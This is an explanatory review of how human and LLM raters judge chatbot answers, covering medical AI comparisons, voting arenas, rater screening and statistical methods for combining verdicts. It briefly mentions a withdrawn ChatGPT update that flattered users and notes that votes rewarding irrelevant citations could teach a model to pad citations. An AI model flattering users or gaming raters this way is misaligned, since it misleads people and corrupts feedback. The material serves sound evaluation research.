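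The systems also differed. Both evaluations included Gemini 3.1 Pro, so new general models can't be the whole explanation. But OpenEvidence does not publish version numbers and may have improved between February and June. Feng and colleagues used its API because copying answers from the website can damage or truncate them, and they displayed every answer in the same format. If copying made the answers in the Nature Medicine study harder to read, it would have lowered their clarity scores, but this probably does not explain the whole gap. If OpenEvidence's 3.24 is a simple average of the four qualities, the three qualities other than clarity average about 3.37, still below the general models' overall scores.

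About half of the physicians in Real-POCQi had OpenEvidence accounts and might have recognised or preferred its style. They gave it a lead of 33.8 points on accuracy, but physicians without accounts still gave it a lead of 22.6 points. Feng and colleagues also gave the same pairs of answers to three general models, which mostly ranked OpenEvidence first too but ordered the other systems differently. This agreement between different kinds of judges makes it less likely that the choice of graders caused the conflicting results, but it doesn't show how the 12 physicians from the Nature Medicine study would have judged those answers.

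Researchers could test whether the graders or the material caused the difference by having each group grade the other study's answers in the same format. If both groups preferred the general models on one set and OpenEvidence on the other, the difference would come from the material. It would come from the graders if each group kept its original preference on both sets. Feng and colleagues have published their questions, answers and ratings, so other physicians could already grade those answers. The Nature Medicine researchers released their rubric and some sample questions but not the full set.

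### Who paid for the comparison

According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI*, OpenEvidence approached a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, about a new study days after the Nature Medicine article appeared. TechTarget also writes that OpenEvidence did not disclose its involvement, but the preprint states that the company helped plan the data collection, carried it out and paid the physicians. None of the preprint's authors work for OpenEvidence. They fixed the statistical analysis in advance and ran it without knowing which system was which.

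These precautions protect the analysis, but they can't make the sample of questions or physicians neutral. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. Those who took part may have been unusually interested in AI or in OpenEvidence.

OpenEvidence in turn accused the Nature Medicine researchers of a conflict of interest. According to Spichak, the company said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and wrote the paper after it refused. The researchers stand by their results and say they disclosed the relevant interests.

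Companies also run their own comparisons. Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026) describes 1,315 side-by-side evaluations in which physicians who expressed a preference favoured the company's product, DoxGPT, more than twice as often as the alternative. A sponsor can influence such results without being dishonest, by choosing questions that suit its product or by asking raters to judge qualities on which the product does well.

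Companies also choose which benchmarks to accept. OpenEvidence dismissed the public benchmarks in the Nature Medicine study partly because models had already seen the questions. But Kucharski points out in *Benchmark bickering* that the company had earlier promoted its own perfect score on the US medical licensing exam, and asks whether anyone would have called the exam unrepresentative if the tool had failed it. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that the company announced another perfect score, on MedQA, in September 2026. The company also replaced the default model on its platform, so neither evaluation describes the current product.

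### Experts outside their own topic

Neither medical evaluation had the same physicians judge answers both inside and outside their specialty. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) came closer to doing so in computer science. They recruited five experts, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree, to judge long research reports written by AI systems.

In the "near-expert" condition, four of the experts each chose five existing questions in or close to their field. In the "deep-expert" condition, all five experts each wrote five questions on topics they knew very well, ideally from their own research. In both conditions, the experts marked passages that did not address the question, and an LLM judge did the same.

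The researchers then took the ten questions in each condition on which the experts and the LLM judge disagreed most. They showed the experts 151 disagreements about relevance, with the model's reasoning where it was available. The experts could keep their own verdict, switch to the model's or call the difference subjective. They kept their own verdict 15% to 17% of the time in both conditions. They switched to the model's verdict significantly more often in the near-expert condition, and called the difference subjective more often on their own topics.

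Switching isn't necessarily a mistake, since the model may have detected something the expert overlooked, and nobody independently checked which verdict was right. The two conditions used different questions, so one may have had harder or more ambiguous ones. The 151 disagreements came from only five people and 20 reports, so the significance test is less convincing than it would be with 151 independent cases. Some of the near-expert questions were within the experts' own fields, so the study provides little evidence of how someone from a more distant field would behave.

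Before this review, the experts' combined scores for relevance, coverage and citations had agreed with the LLM judge's 67% of the time in the near-expert condition and 59% in the deep-expert condition. Hwang and colleagues conclude that LLM judges resemble near-experts more than deep experts. For the deep-expert condition, the researchers had to replace Elicit, a system whose reports had caused much of the earlier disagreement between people and the LLM judge. That change should have raised agreement, so the drop makes their conclusion more credible.

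The pattern varied by quality. Agreement on relevance was higher in the deep-expert condition, at 55% against 43%, although the rank correlation was slightly lower. Agreement on whether citations fully supported the claims fell from 63% to 53%. The researchers suggest that people who know the literature expect more support for a claim.

A test of whether one group's judgments hold for another should collect each rater's verdict before that rater sees anyone else's. If experts in adjacent fields tend to defer to confident explanations, showing them a specialist's or a model's verdict first will make the groups look more alike than they are.

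### When to expect transfer

Rankings are most likely to transfer between groups when the systems differ greatly in quality. When Hwang and colleagues compared a strong system with a weak one, pairs of experts agreed on the better report 73% of the time, and the LLM judge agreed with the experts 84% of the time. For the two best systems, these rates were 55% and 43%. General physicians or users may therefore be good enough to confirm that a new model is much better than an old one, but not to choose between two models of similar quality.

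The same study shows that rankings of systems can transfer better than judgments of individual reports. The LLM judge's ranking of six systems correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.40, while the correlation for individual reports was 0.25. Without Elicit, one of the six systems, the correlation between the rankings rose to 0.70. A single system whose style or format affects the two judges differently can therefore make transfer look much worse, so researchers should check whether their result depends on one system.

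Groups are also more likely to agree when they have the same facts, such as a reference answer, and apply the same criterion. Shared facts help less with a question such as "Which answer is more useful?" because the groups may want different things from an answer, as the dietitians and lay users did in the study by Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues. Two groups could judge every quality the same way and still give different overall scores, which is another reason to ask about each quality separately.

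One group's judgments usually don't hold for another when only one of the groups can recognise the problem, and average scores can hide this. In *What Users Cannot See*, average lay scores matched the experts' about as well as the experts matched each other, yet the lay majority missed 12 of the 30 clear cases of endorsement. Before replacing specialists with cheaper raters, a developer should therefore also take the errors that specialists agree on and measure how many of them the cheaper raters catch. For a medical chatbot, that means collecting enough dangerous answers to test the raters on, since a random sample may contain hardly any.

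## Collecting feedback from a mixed population of users

Researchers running a controlled study know who judged each answer, but the developer of a public chatbot usually doesn't, because a pharmacist and a schoolchild use the same feedback buttons. How much the developer can learn about correctness depends on the kind of feedback users give and the information the system has about them.

### What each kind of feedback records

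A thumbs up or down takes one click, so it is easy for users to give and for developers to collect. Clicking is optional, and people with strong reactions probably do it more often. Someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain about it. A thumbs down can also mean that an answer was too long, or true but unwelcome. Users sometimes reward flattery, which contributed to the sycophantic ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

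People's standards for such verdicts also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The study used only pairs of models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Individual voters became harsher, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote than earlier newcomers had been. If users who rate answers with thumbs up or down also become harsher, a rise in thumbs down may reflect higher expectations rather than a worse model.

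Developers can correct for changes in how harshly users judge by keeping some unchanged models in use and tracking the verdicts on them. Chen and colleagues estimated how harsh users were each month from votes on other models. Subtracting that estimate reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

Choices between two answers were steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. But a choice doesn't show whether either answer is true, and people may not be very attached to their choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped participants' preferences, and participants didn't notice 91% of the swaps. They may still have chosen carefully and then forgotten which unfamiliar text was which.

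Asking raters to choose between texts can be expensive if every rater has to compare all of them. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had 20 people judge eight texts by four models, with five people using each of four methods. They estimated that a study large enough to compare the models would cost €169 if raters scored each text and €3,673 if raters compared pairs, mostly because comparing pairs would require 299 participants instead of 32. These estimates are very uncertain because only five people used each method.

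The rest of the burden comes from the number of judgments. Eight texts make 28 pairs, so comparing them on ten qualities took 280 choices, while scoring them took 80 ratings. Each choice was quicker, taking about 13 seconds compared with 20 for a rating. A voting site removes most of the burden because each visitor can judge a single pair.

Written comments and corrections are more informative than votes, but few people provide them. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) describes a voting site for clinicians where only 153 of 1,571 votes came with a reason. About a third of these reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth accuracy. One commenter explained that an image showed a neurofibrillary tangle, a sign of Alzheimer's disease, and that one of the models had invented a different structure. A developer can use a comment like that to fix a specific error, but a comment like "more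 detailed" is much less helpful. Corrections can be wrong, so someone who knows the subject has to check them.

Rubric marks can record correctness separately from clarity or tone. Ordinary users seldom have a reason to fill in a long form, so rubrics mostly suit recruited raters. The main drawbacks are the effort of writing good criteria and the time raters need to apply them. In the study by Popp and colleagues, people who answered yes-or-no questions about ten qualities of the eight texts took 33 minutes on average.

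Developers can also infer satisfaction from behaviour, such as whether a user rephrases the question, copies the answer or leaves. Every user produces these signals without extra effort, so they don't depend on who chooses to respond. But they are hard to interpret. In about 20% of MedArena conversations, the clinician wrote again before voting, which could mean the first answer was poor or good enough to build on. Even acting on an answer is weak evidence that it was correct, as the bromide case shows. To find out what a signal means, a developer can ask a sample of users why they rephrased or left, and have experts check the answers they received.

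### How a system can learn who is an expert

Requiring credentials is the strictest way to check a user's profession. Clinicians can sign in to MedArena through Doximity, a professional network that links accounts to US licences, or with the identification number that the US assigns to healthcare providers. Clinicians outside the US must also submit credentials, but MedArena does not verify those credentials, so not every voter is a confirmed clinician.

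Licensed clinicians also aren't experts on every medical question. MedArena users write their own questions, and clinicians often ask about things they are unsure of, so they may be voting on answers to questions they needed help with.

Asking users about their occupation is cheaper, but they can exaggerate or lie. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong et al., 2026) used résumés instead. It studied Scale AI's Showdown, which gives contributors free access to leading models and occasionally invites them to compare two answers. An LLM sorted each person's latest job title into one of 12 professions. These groups are broad, so a surgeon and a psychiatrist would both count as experts on any medical question.

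Test questions measure skill directly. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of sentiment in online comments about an uprising in Bangladesh, required its 14 annotators to reach a kappa of at least 0.65 before starting. The researchers then mixed in comments with known labels at a rate of 2%. They paused and retrained anyone whose agreement fell too low, and reviewed the affected labels.

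If 2% of items are test items, an annotator sees only ten in every 500. Someone who is right 90% of the time has a 26% chance of getting two or more of them wrong, and someone who is right 70% of the time has a 15% chance of getting at least nine right. Ten items are too few to separate good raters from mediocre ones reliably. Testing users of a public chatbot is even harder, because the developer would have to knowingly show them wrong answers.

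A system can also infer a user's expertise from their question. This requires nothing extra from the user, but the inference can be wrong because a beginner can ask an advanced question. The Arena Expert leaderboard, which ranks models by votes on expert-level questions, uses this method.

### Three voting platforms

In MedArena, SciArena and Arena Expert, people compare two anonymous answers to a question they wrote themselves, and a Bradley–Terry model turns their votes into rankings. The three differ in many ways, including how they select voters.

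| | MedArena | SciArena | Arena Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Clinicians, verified if in the US | At first 102 trained researchers, later also the public | Anyone |
| Votes | 1,571 | 20,832 | Votes on about 5.5% of the site's questions |
| Questions | Medical | About scientific literature | Any subject, if an LLM labels the question as expert |
| Sources | Some models can cite web pages | Both models receive the same papers | No shared set of sources |
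| Formatting | Chosen by each model | Plain text | Chosen by each model, with a statistical correction |
| Unreleased models | Excluded | Excluded | Companies can test them anonymously |

Clinicians voting on MedArena spent a median of 55 seconds on each pair of answers. The site recruited clinicians more easily than it kept them voting. According to Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025), it collected more than 1,200 votes from over 300 clinicians between early March and late April 2025. By November the total was 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians, so fewer than 400 votes had arrived in the six months after April.

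Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (*SciArena*, 2025) recruited researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers, and gave them an hour of training. All 102 were graduate or PhD students, so they were domain experts but not senior ones. For 400 of the comparisons, a second person with a closely matching background also voted, and the two votes agreed 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. When the original voters judged the same comparisons again at least two weeks later, they repeated their vote 94% of the time.

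This is much higher than the agreement between Hwang and colleagues' experts, who chose the same research report 55% to 73% of the time. SciArena's training, shared sources and plain text may all have given its voters fewer reasons to disagree.

After SciArena opened to the public, Zhao and colleagues reviewed 150 of the new votes. They could not judge 17 because the subject was unfamiliar. Of the other 133, they considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong. Because the sample is small, the true share of wrong votes could be from about 5% to 15%. Only one person reviewed each vote, so the result also depends on that person's judgment.

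Arena does not verify that its voters are experts. Wu and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena requires no authentication, and the voter identifiers that Chen and colleagues used came from network addresses. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* explains that an LLM labels questions as expert by reading only the question and estimating whether it reflects expert reasoning. LMArena acknowledges that these labels are noisier than those of human experts. For example, an economics student could easily have written one question labelled as expert, which asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its use in game theory. Arena's own descriptions can still suggest that its users are known to be experts. A help page by Arena (2026) refers to questions from "expert contributors", and LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* refers to expert users.

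Arena also has different rules for the models. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies can test several anonymous versions of an unreleased model and receive the conversations. A company could release whichever version voters liked best, although Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. These rules could affect the rankings even if Arena had the same voters as the other two sites.

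### What "expert advantage" measures

LMArena calculates a model's "expert advantage" by subtracting its score on general questions from its score on expert ones. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 on general questions and 1545 on expert ones, an advantage of +85. Grok 4.1 scored 1465 and 1440, an advantage of −25. On the usual scale for such scores, excluding ties, Grok would win about 51% of general comparisons between the two models, but Opus would win about 65% of expert ones.

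LMArena attributes the wider gaps between models on expert questions to experts' higher standards. However, harder questions can widen the gaps even with the same judges, because two models that both handle easy questions well may differ on difficult ones. The subjects also differ, with more mathematics and engineering among the expert questions.

Some of LMArena's results support this explanation. LMArena selects questions for its "hard" category by features such as complexity and specificity. With equal numbers of votes, the top 30 models' scores spanned 56 points on all questions, 66 on hard ones and 84 on expert ones, so selecting for difficulty also widened the gaps between models. Models that reason at length before answering, which should help most with difficult problems, had a median expert advantage of +15, compared with −9 for other models. There are exceptions, such as Opus 4.5,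 which had a larger expert advantage without extended reasoning than with it.

The Showdown results help separate the effect of who is judging from the effect of the questions, because Gu and colleagues knew the voters' professions. In 108,176 comparisons, profession predicted which models people preferred, even after adjusting for topic. The test statistic would average 209 if profession made no difference. It was 393 without the adjustment and 305 with it, so adjusting for topic removed about half of the excess over 209. With this many votes, even a small effect can be statistically significant.

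The remaining effect could still arise because experts ask harder questions. In their own fields, 61% of medical professionals' questions and 51% of legal professionals' questions were highly difficult, much larger shares than among non-experts. Adjusting for topic does not remove this difference, so isolating the effect of the judges would require both groups to judge the same answers.

Arena Expert can be useful even if its voters are not experts. LMArena compared its ranking with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark on which professionals judge work from their own occupations. Five models appear in both rankings. The rankings agree on the order of nine of the ten possible pairs if GDPval tested the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1, and seven if it tested the other version. Five models are too few to show that the expert label makes the votes more accurate.

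### Citations and length

SciArena's voters distinguished between good and bad citations, while users of Search Arena, a voting site for models that search the web, did not. Zhao and colleagues took 3,000 SciArena votes and had an LLM label whether each citation supported the answer. They estimated how much various features affected the vote and compared the results with those published for Search Arena. Positive numbers mean voters tended to favour answers with more of the feature.

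| Feature | SciArena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.039 | 0.209 |
| Supporting citations | 0.155 | 0.29 |
| Irrelevant citations | −0.154 | 0.27 |
| Answer length | 0.141 | 0.33 |

SciArena's figure for irrelevant citations also includes citations that contradicted the answer. Search Arena's users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, so training a model on their votes could teach it to add citations regardless of their content, while training on SciArena's votes would discourage this.

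The researchers on SciArena may have checked the sources or recognised the papers, but the site's design could also explain part of the difference. SciArena gave both models the same 30 passages from the literature, so the citations mainly reflected how well each model used those passages. On Search Arena, a model that cited many sources may have searched more thoroughly and therefore written a better answer.

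Answer length influenced votes less on SciArena than on Chatbot Arena, where the estimate was 0.25, or Search Arena. This may be partly because SciArena showed answers in plain text, without the headings and lists that make long answers look well organised. On MedArena, where clinicians voted, the estimate was 0.118, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.073 to 0.322. If the estimates are on the same scale, this interval includes Chatbot Arena's 0.25, so the votes don't show that length influenced clinicians less than the public.

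Clinicians were also significantly more likely to choose an answer that contained bold text, and adjusting for style moved Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from first place to third. Although MedArena verifies voters' credentials, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that votes may still favour answers that are persuasive but incorrect.

### Screening out careless raters

Some raters don't read what they are judging. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), researchers hired online workers to label the stance of Reddit posts and found that several of the most productive ones answered at random or in a fixed pattern. These workers had met the usual entry requirement, an approval rate of at least 98% on past tasks. The researchers explain that many employers avoid rejecting bad work for fear of negative reviews.

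The researchers then calculated how often each worker agreed with the majority of the seven others who had labelled the same post. After they removed the suspect workers and replaced their labels, agreement rose from 0.746 to 0.866 in one affected batch and from 0.710 to 0.908 in the other. Part of such a rise is automatic, because removing people who disagree increases agreement even if they were right. The method can also miss careless workers. Most of the posts took neither side, so someone who always chose "neither" would usually match the majority.

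*PhyGround* (2026), a benchmark for the physical realism of AI-generated video, removed raters only when they showed several warning signs together. The signs were giving nearly constant scores, giving the same score to every quality of a video, differing greatly from other raters, and behaving unusually on the platform. This reduced the number of raters from 459 to 352.

Requiring several signs of carelessness gives some protection to people with unusual standards. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, a filter based only on agreement might have removed Psychiatrist C, the outlier on boundaries. But C gave different scores for other qualities, so the tests for constant or copied scores would not have flagged C as careless.

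Removing inconsistent raters can change the results a great deal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often give ratings without holding a real opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. In two datasets used to study RLHF, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency was biased in one direction, so collecting more ratings from the same kinds of people would not cancel it out.

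The choice of filter can decide the label, but we can't tell from these results which label is correct. Removing raters at random would also change some verdicts, because a close vote can depend on one or two people. Careful raters may also be inconsistent when a question is ambiguous. Still, checking whether raters agree with themselves is less likely to exclude minority views than checking whether they agree with others, because someone with an unusual but settled opinion can pass the first check.

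### Protecting correct minority judgments

SciArena and Chatbot Arena look for suspicious voters by measuring how unusual each of their votes is compared with earlier votes on the same models, then combining the results into a score. Suppose a specialist recognises an error that most people miss and casts ten votes, each for a choice that only 10% of earlier voters made. The specialist's score is −2 × 10 × ln(0.1), or about 46. With an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold after ten votes is about 37.6, so the system would flag the specialist if it ran the test at that point.

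The test measures only how unusual the votes are, so it can also flag someone who is trying to manipulate the ranking. Automatically deleting flagged votes could therefore remove some of the most useful feedback on factual errors.

For factual questions, a developer can have a specialist review the flagged votes before excluding anyone. The specialist should not see the earlier votes. At MedArena's median of 55 seconds per comparison, checking all ten votes in the example would take about nine minutes, though the specialist may need more time to look up sources. For questions of taste or values, the developer should exclude people only for signs of carelessness or manipulation, not for disagreeing.

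## Combining judgments from raters of unequal reliability

After removing careless raters, a developer still has conflicting verdicts on many answers and usually needs one label per answer. Counting votes, the obvious method, works only under conditions that ratings of chatbot answers often don't meet.

### Majority vote

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, assumes that voters make their errors independently and that each is right with the same probability, which is above one half (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). Under these assumptions, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each rater is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right 98% of the time.

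When raters are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the result worse. Suppose an answer repeats a common misconception, and each of 11 independent raters has a 40% chance of judging it correctly. The majority is right only about 25% of the time. With 101 raters, this falls to about 2%. The vote count doesn't reveal the problem, because 11 raters would split seven to four just as often if each had a 60% chance of being right.

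Raters who do well on average can still fail in this way on some questions. Suppose they are right 80% of the time on ordinary questions, which make up four-fifths of the total, and 40% of the time on the rest, which are deceptive. Each rater is then right 72% of the time overall, and a majority vote of 11 raters is right on 84% of questions. A much larger group gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the deceptive ones wrong, so its accuracy falls back towards 80%.

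### Weighting votes by accuracy

Equal votes also make no use of anything the developer knows about which raters are more accurate. In 1982, Nitzan and Paroush derived the best rule for combining votes from independent raters of known accuracy. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) discusses this rule.

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Suppose a rater with accuracy p approves an answer. The rater approves correct answers with probability p and wrong ones with probability 1 − p, so the approval multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by p/(1 − p). A rejection divides the odds by the same amount. If the raters are independent, the developer can multiply all these factors together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote has a weight of

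w = log(p / (1 − p))

If correct and wrong answers are equally common, the side with the larger total weight is more likely to be right.

| Rater's accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 40% | −0.41 |

An expert who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and a user who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Five users who all disagree with the expert have a total weight of just over 2, so it takes six who agree with one another to outvote the expert. But six users will often disagree with one another. A majority vote of such users would need about 40 people to be right as often as the expert.

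A user's approvals and flags can deserve different weights. The user in the earlier example flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. A flag from this user multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by 0.6/0.1 = 6, so its weight is log(6) = 1.79. An approval multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, so its weight is log(2.25) = 0.81. The developer can also allow for how often the model is right. If 80% of its answers are correct, the score for approval starts at log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

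The developer has to estimate accuracies, for instance from test questions. Someone who gets three out of three right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This weight can't become infinite, but it makes less use of a very good rater. The 90% expert would have a weight of 0.4 and each 60% user 0.1, so outvoting the expert would take five users instead of six.

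*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that a developer with few labelled test questions usually does better using them to calibrate a whole panel of LLM judges than to pick the best judges and drop the rest. The weights help explain why, since even a rater who is right 60% of the time adds some information if the raters' errors are independent.

### Shared errors

Raters often make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose an answer links to a web page, and such pages support the correct judgment on 70% of questions. Each user reads the page correctly 75% of the time and has no other information. A user is then right 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60% of the time, as before.

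If six users who are each right 60% of the time independently agree, the odds that they are right are 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1. If all six rely on the same page, their agreement shows only which answer the page supports, and the odds are about 7 to 3. Adding more users who rely on that page doesn't improve the odds, because none of them knows whether it is misleading. An expert who works independently and is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so no number of these users should outvote the expert.

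Dietrich and List (2004) prove in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that as a jury grows, the accuracy of its majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. For example, if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, a larger jury is only more likely to interpret the hair as evidence of guilt.

In the web page example, the correlation between two users' errors is 0.22. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found nearly the same average correlation, 0.21, among ten LLM judges. They calculated that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, one system seemed significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

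Raters' errors also coincide because some questions are hard for everyone. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) separates this from other causes by simulating judges who make the same kinds of errors on questions of similar difficulty but vote independently. If the real majority is less accurate than the simulated one, something besides difficulty is making the judges' errors coincide. The same check would work for human raters, but it requires answers that the developer already knows to be correct or incorrect.

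### Accuracy without an answer key

Disagreement between raters gives some information about their accuracy even when nobody knows which answers are correct. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, starts from the fact that two raters who disagree can't both be right. If they agree on everything, they may both be right every time or wrong every time, so agreement alone doesn't rule out any level of accuracy.

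In the HealthBench data, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had two graders. If every case had one right verdict, one physician was wrong in each disagreement, so at least about 11% of the judgments were wrong. The true share could be much higher, because this doesn't count cases where both physicians made the same mistake.

Counting how often each rater gives each verdict can be enough to reveal errors. In one of Corrada-Emmanuel's examples, the creators of a benchmark and GPT-4 each compared 25 pairs of answers. The creators called ten pairs ties and GPT-4 called three, so they must have disagreed on at least seven. If eight pairs were really ties, GPT-4 can't have recognised more than three of them.

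With three raters, a developer can estimate each one's accuracy by assuming that their errors are independent and that each is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers. Two raters with accuracies p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This rearranges to

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Suppose an expert agrees with each of two users on 58% of answers, and the users agree with each other on 52%. Combining the three equations gives, for the expert,

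(2p − 1)² = (0.16 × 0.16) / 0.04 = 0.64

So 2p − 1 is 0.8 and the expert's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 60% for each user. The developer has to assume that the raters are generally better than chance, because accuracies of 10% for the expert and 40% for each user would produce the same agreement rates.

Shared errors can make the formula rank the users above the expert. If the two users rely on the same web pages, they might agree with each other on 70% of answers, while each still agrees with the expert on 58%. The formula would then estimate the users' accuracy at 82% and the expert's at 63%, although their true accuracies are 60% and 90%.

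The estimates also need a lot of data. With 1,000 answers, the 95% confidence interval for an agreement rate of 52% runs from about 49% to 55%. That interval includes 50%, and the formula for the expert divides by zero if the measured rate is 50%.

### Dawid and Skene's method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more general method for patient records in which the true response is unknown. Their method describes each rater with an error table instead of a single accuracy. For yes-or-no verdicts, the table gives the share of correct answers the rater approves and the share of wrong answers the rater flags.

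Suppose five raters judge ten answers. A and B give the same verdict on all ten, while C, D and E often disagree with them and with one another. A and B flag the tenth answer, but C, D and E approve it. The method then works as follows:

1. Guess the truth by majority vote. Suppose this makes five answers correct, including the tenth, and five wrong.
2. Compare each rater with these guesses. A and B approved four of the five correct answers and flagged all five wrong ones. C, D and E each approved three of the five correct answers and flagged three of the five wrong ones.
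3. Use these error tables to judge the answers again. If the tenth answer is correct, the probability of the votes it received is 0.2² × 0.6³ = 0.0086. If it is wrong, the probability is 1² × 0.4³ = 0.064. The votes are 7.4 times as likely if the answer is wrong, so there is an 88% chance that it is wrong.
4. Update the error tables and repeat until the results stop changing.

In the second round, A and B look even better. If we round the 88% up and count the tenth answer as wrong, they have made no errors at all. C, D and E have each approved two of four correct answers and flagged three of six wrong ones, which is no better than tossing a coin. (The actual method keeps the 88% instead of rounding it.)

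The two raters outvote the other three only because they agree with each other consistently. They may be experts, but they would also agree consistently if they had both learned from the same outdated textbook. The method can also underrate a specialist who notices errors that everyone else misses, because it counts most of the specialist's lone flags as mistakes. Developers can reduce this risk by having specialists research some of the answers first and keeping those labels fixed while the method runs.

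It is also implausible that A and B never make mistakes. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes software for this kind of analysis, notes that the method often estimates probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in Dawid and Skene's original paper. By default, the software avoids this by using a Bayesian version of the method, which also uses prior assumptions about likely error rates.

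Dawid and Skene's method needs more data when the rating scale is larger, because each rater's error table has more cells to estimate. On a five-point scale, each table has 25. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) combined five LLM judges' scores and measured how well the result correlated with human ratings. On 1,600 news summaries, the method reached a correlation of 0.555, compared with 0.521 for a plain average. With only 50 summaries, the difference almost disappeared (0.529 against 0.526). On samples of 50 translations, the method did slightly worse than the average.

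On a five-point scale, Ahn's own method needs only five numbers per judge: one for how closely the judge's scores follow quality and four for how the judge uses the scale. It reached 0.550 with 50 summaries. The differences are small, so a plain average is a reasonable choice for a few dozen answers.

### Adding the difficulty of the question

In Dawid and Skene's method, a rater has the same error rates on every question. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, also estimates how easy each question is. The probability that rater i judges question j correctly is

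P(right) = σ(αᵢβⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here α is the rater's ability and β, which is always positive, is how easy the question is. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 95% of the time when β is 1.5, but only 55% of the time when β is 0.1.

The optimal weight for a rater on a given question is αβ. A hard question reduces every rater's weight by the same factor, so difficulty doesn't change which judgment has the most total weight. Difficulty does make the result less certain. It also affects the estimates of ability, because a mistake on a hard question counts less against a rater than a mistake on an easy one.

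GLAD estimates fewer parameters than Dawid and Skene's method, which helps with small samples. On Ahn's samples of 50 summaries, GLAD's correlation with human ratings was 0.543.

GLAD can't represent a deceptive question. Because β is always positive, GLAD gives anyone with positive ability a better than even chance of being right, even on the hardest question. If seven of 11 similar raters accept a common misconception, GLAD treats their votes as weak evidence that the misconception is true. Each rater also has only one ability score, so GLAD assigns a cardiologist the same ability on questions about heart failure and eczema unless the developer analyses the two subjects separately.

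### When only a minority knows

In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule that can identify the correct answer even when most people are wrong. Each person gives a verdict and predicts what share of the others will give each verdict. The rule selects the "surprisingly popular" verdict, meaning the one that is more common than people predicted.

Suppose 100 people judge an answer that recommends bromide as table salt. Sixty-five approve it and predict, on average, that 80% of people will do so. The other 35 know that bromide is toxic but expect that many people don't, so they predict 70% approval. The average prediction is 0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 70 = 76.5% approval, or 23.5% rejection. Since 35% actually reject the answer, more than predicted, rejection is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it.

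The surprisingly popular method picks the verdict that gets more votes than raters predicted. It works if raters are unsure which verdict is right and allow for both possibilities when they predict how many others will approve an answer. Their predictions then fall between the approval they would expect for a good answer and the approval they would expect for a bad one. A bad answer gets less approval than predicted, so rejection is surprisingly popular.

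The rule fails if the people who know the truth don't realise how few they are. If the 35 people assumed that bromide's toxicity was common knowledge and predicted only 30% approval, the average prediction would be 62.5%. The actual approval of 65% would be higher than predicted, so the rule would select the wrong verdict. Specialists could easily make this mistake about facts they consider basic.

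A minority with a false belief can also win if its members know that most people disagree with them. Suppose an answer correctly states that a vaccine is safe. The 90% of raters who approve it predict that 97% will approve, and the 10% who reject it predict that 90% will. On average, raters predict 3.7% rejection, but the actual rate is 10%, so rejection is surprisingly popular.
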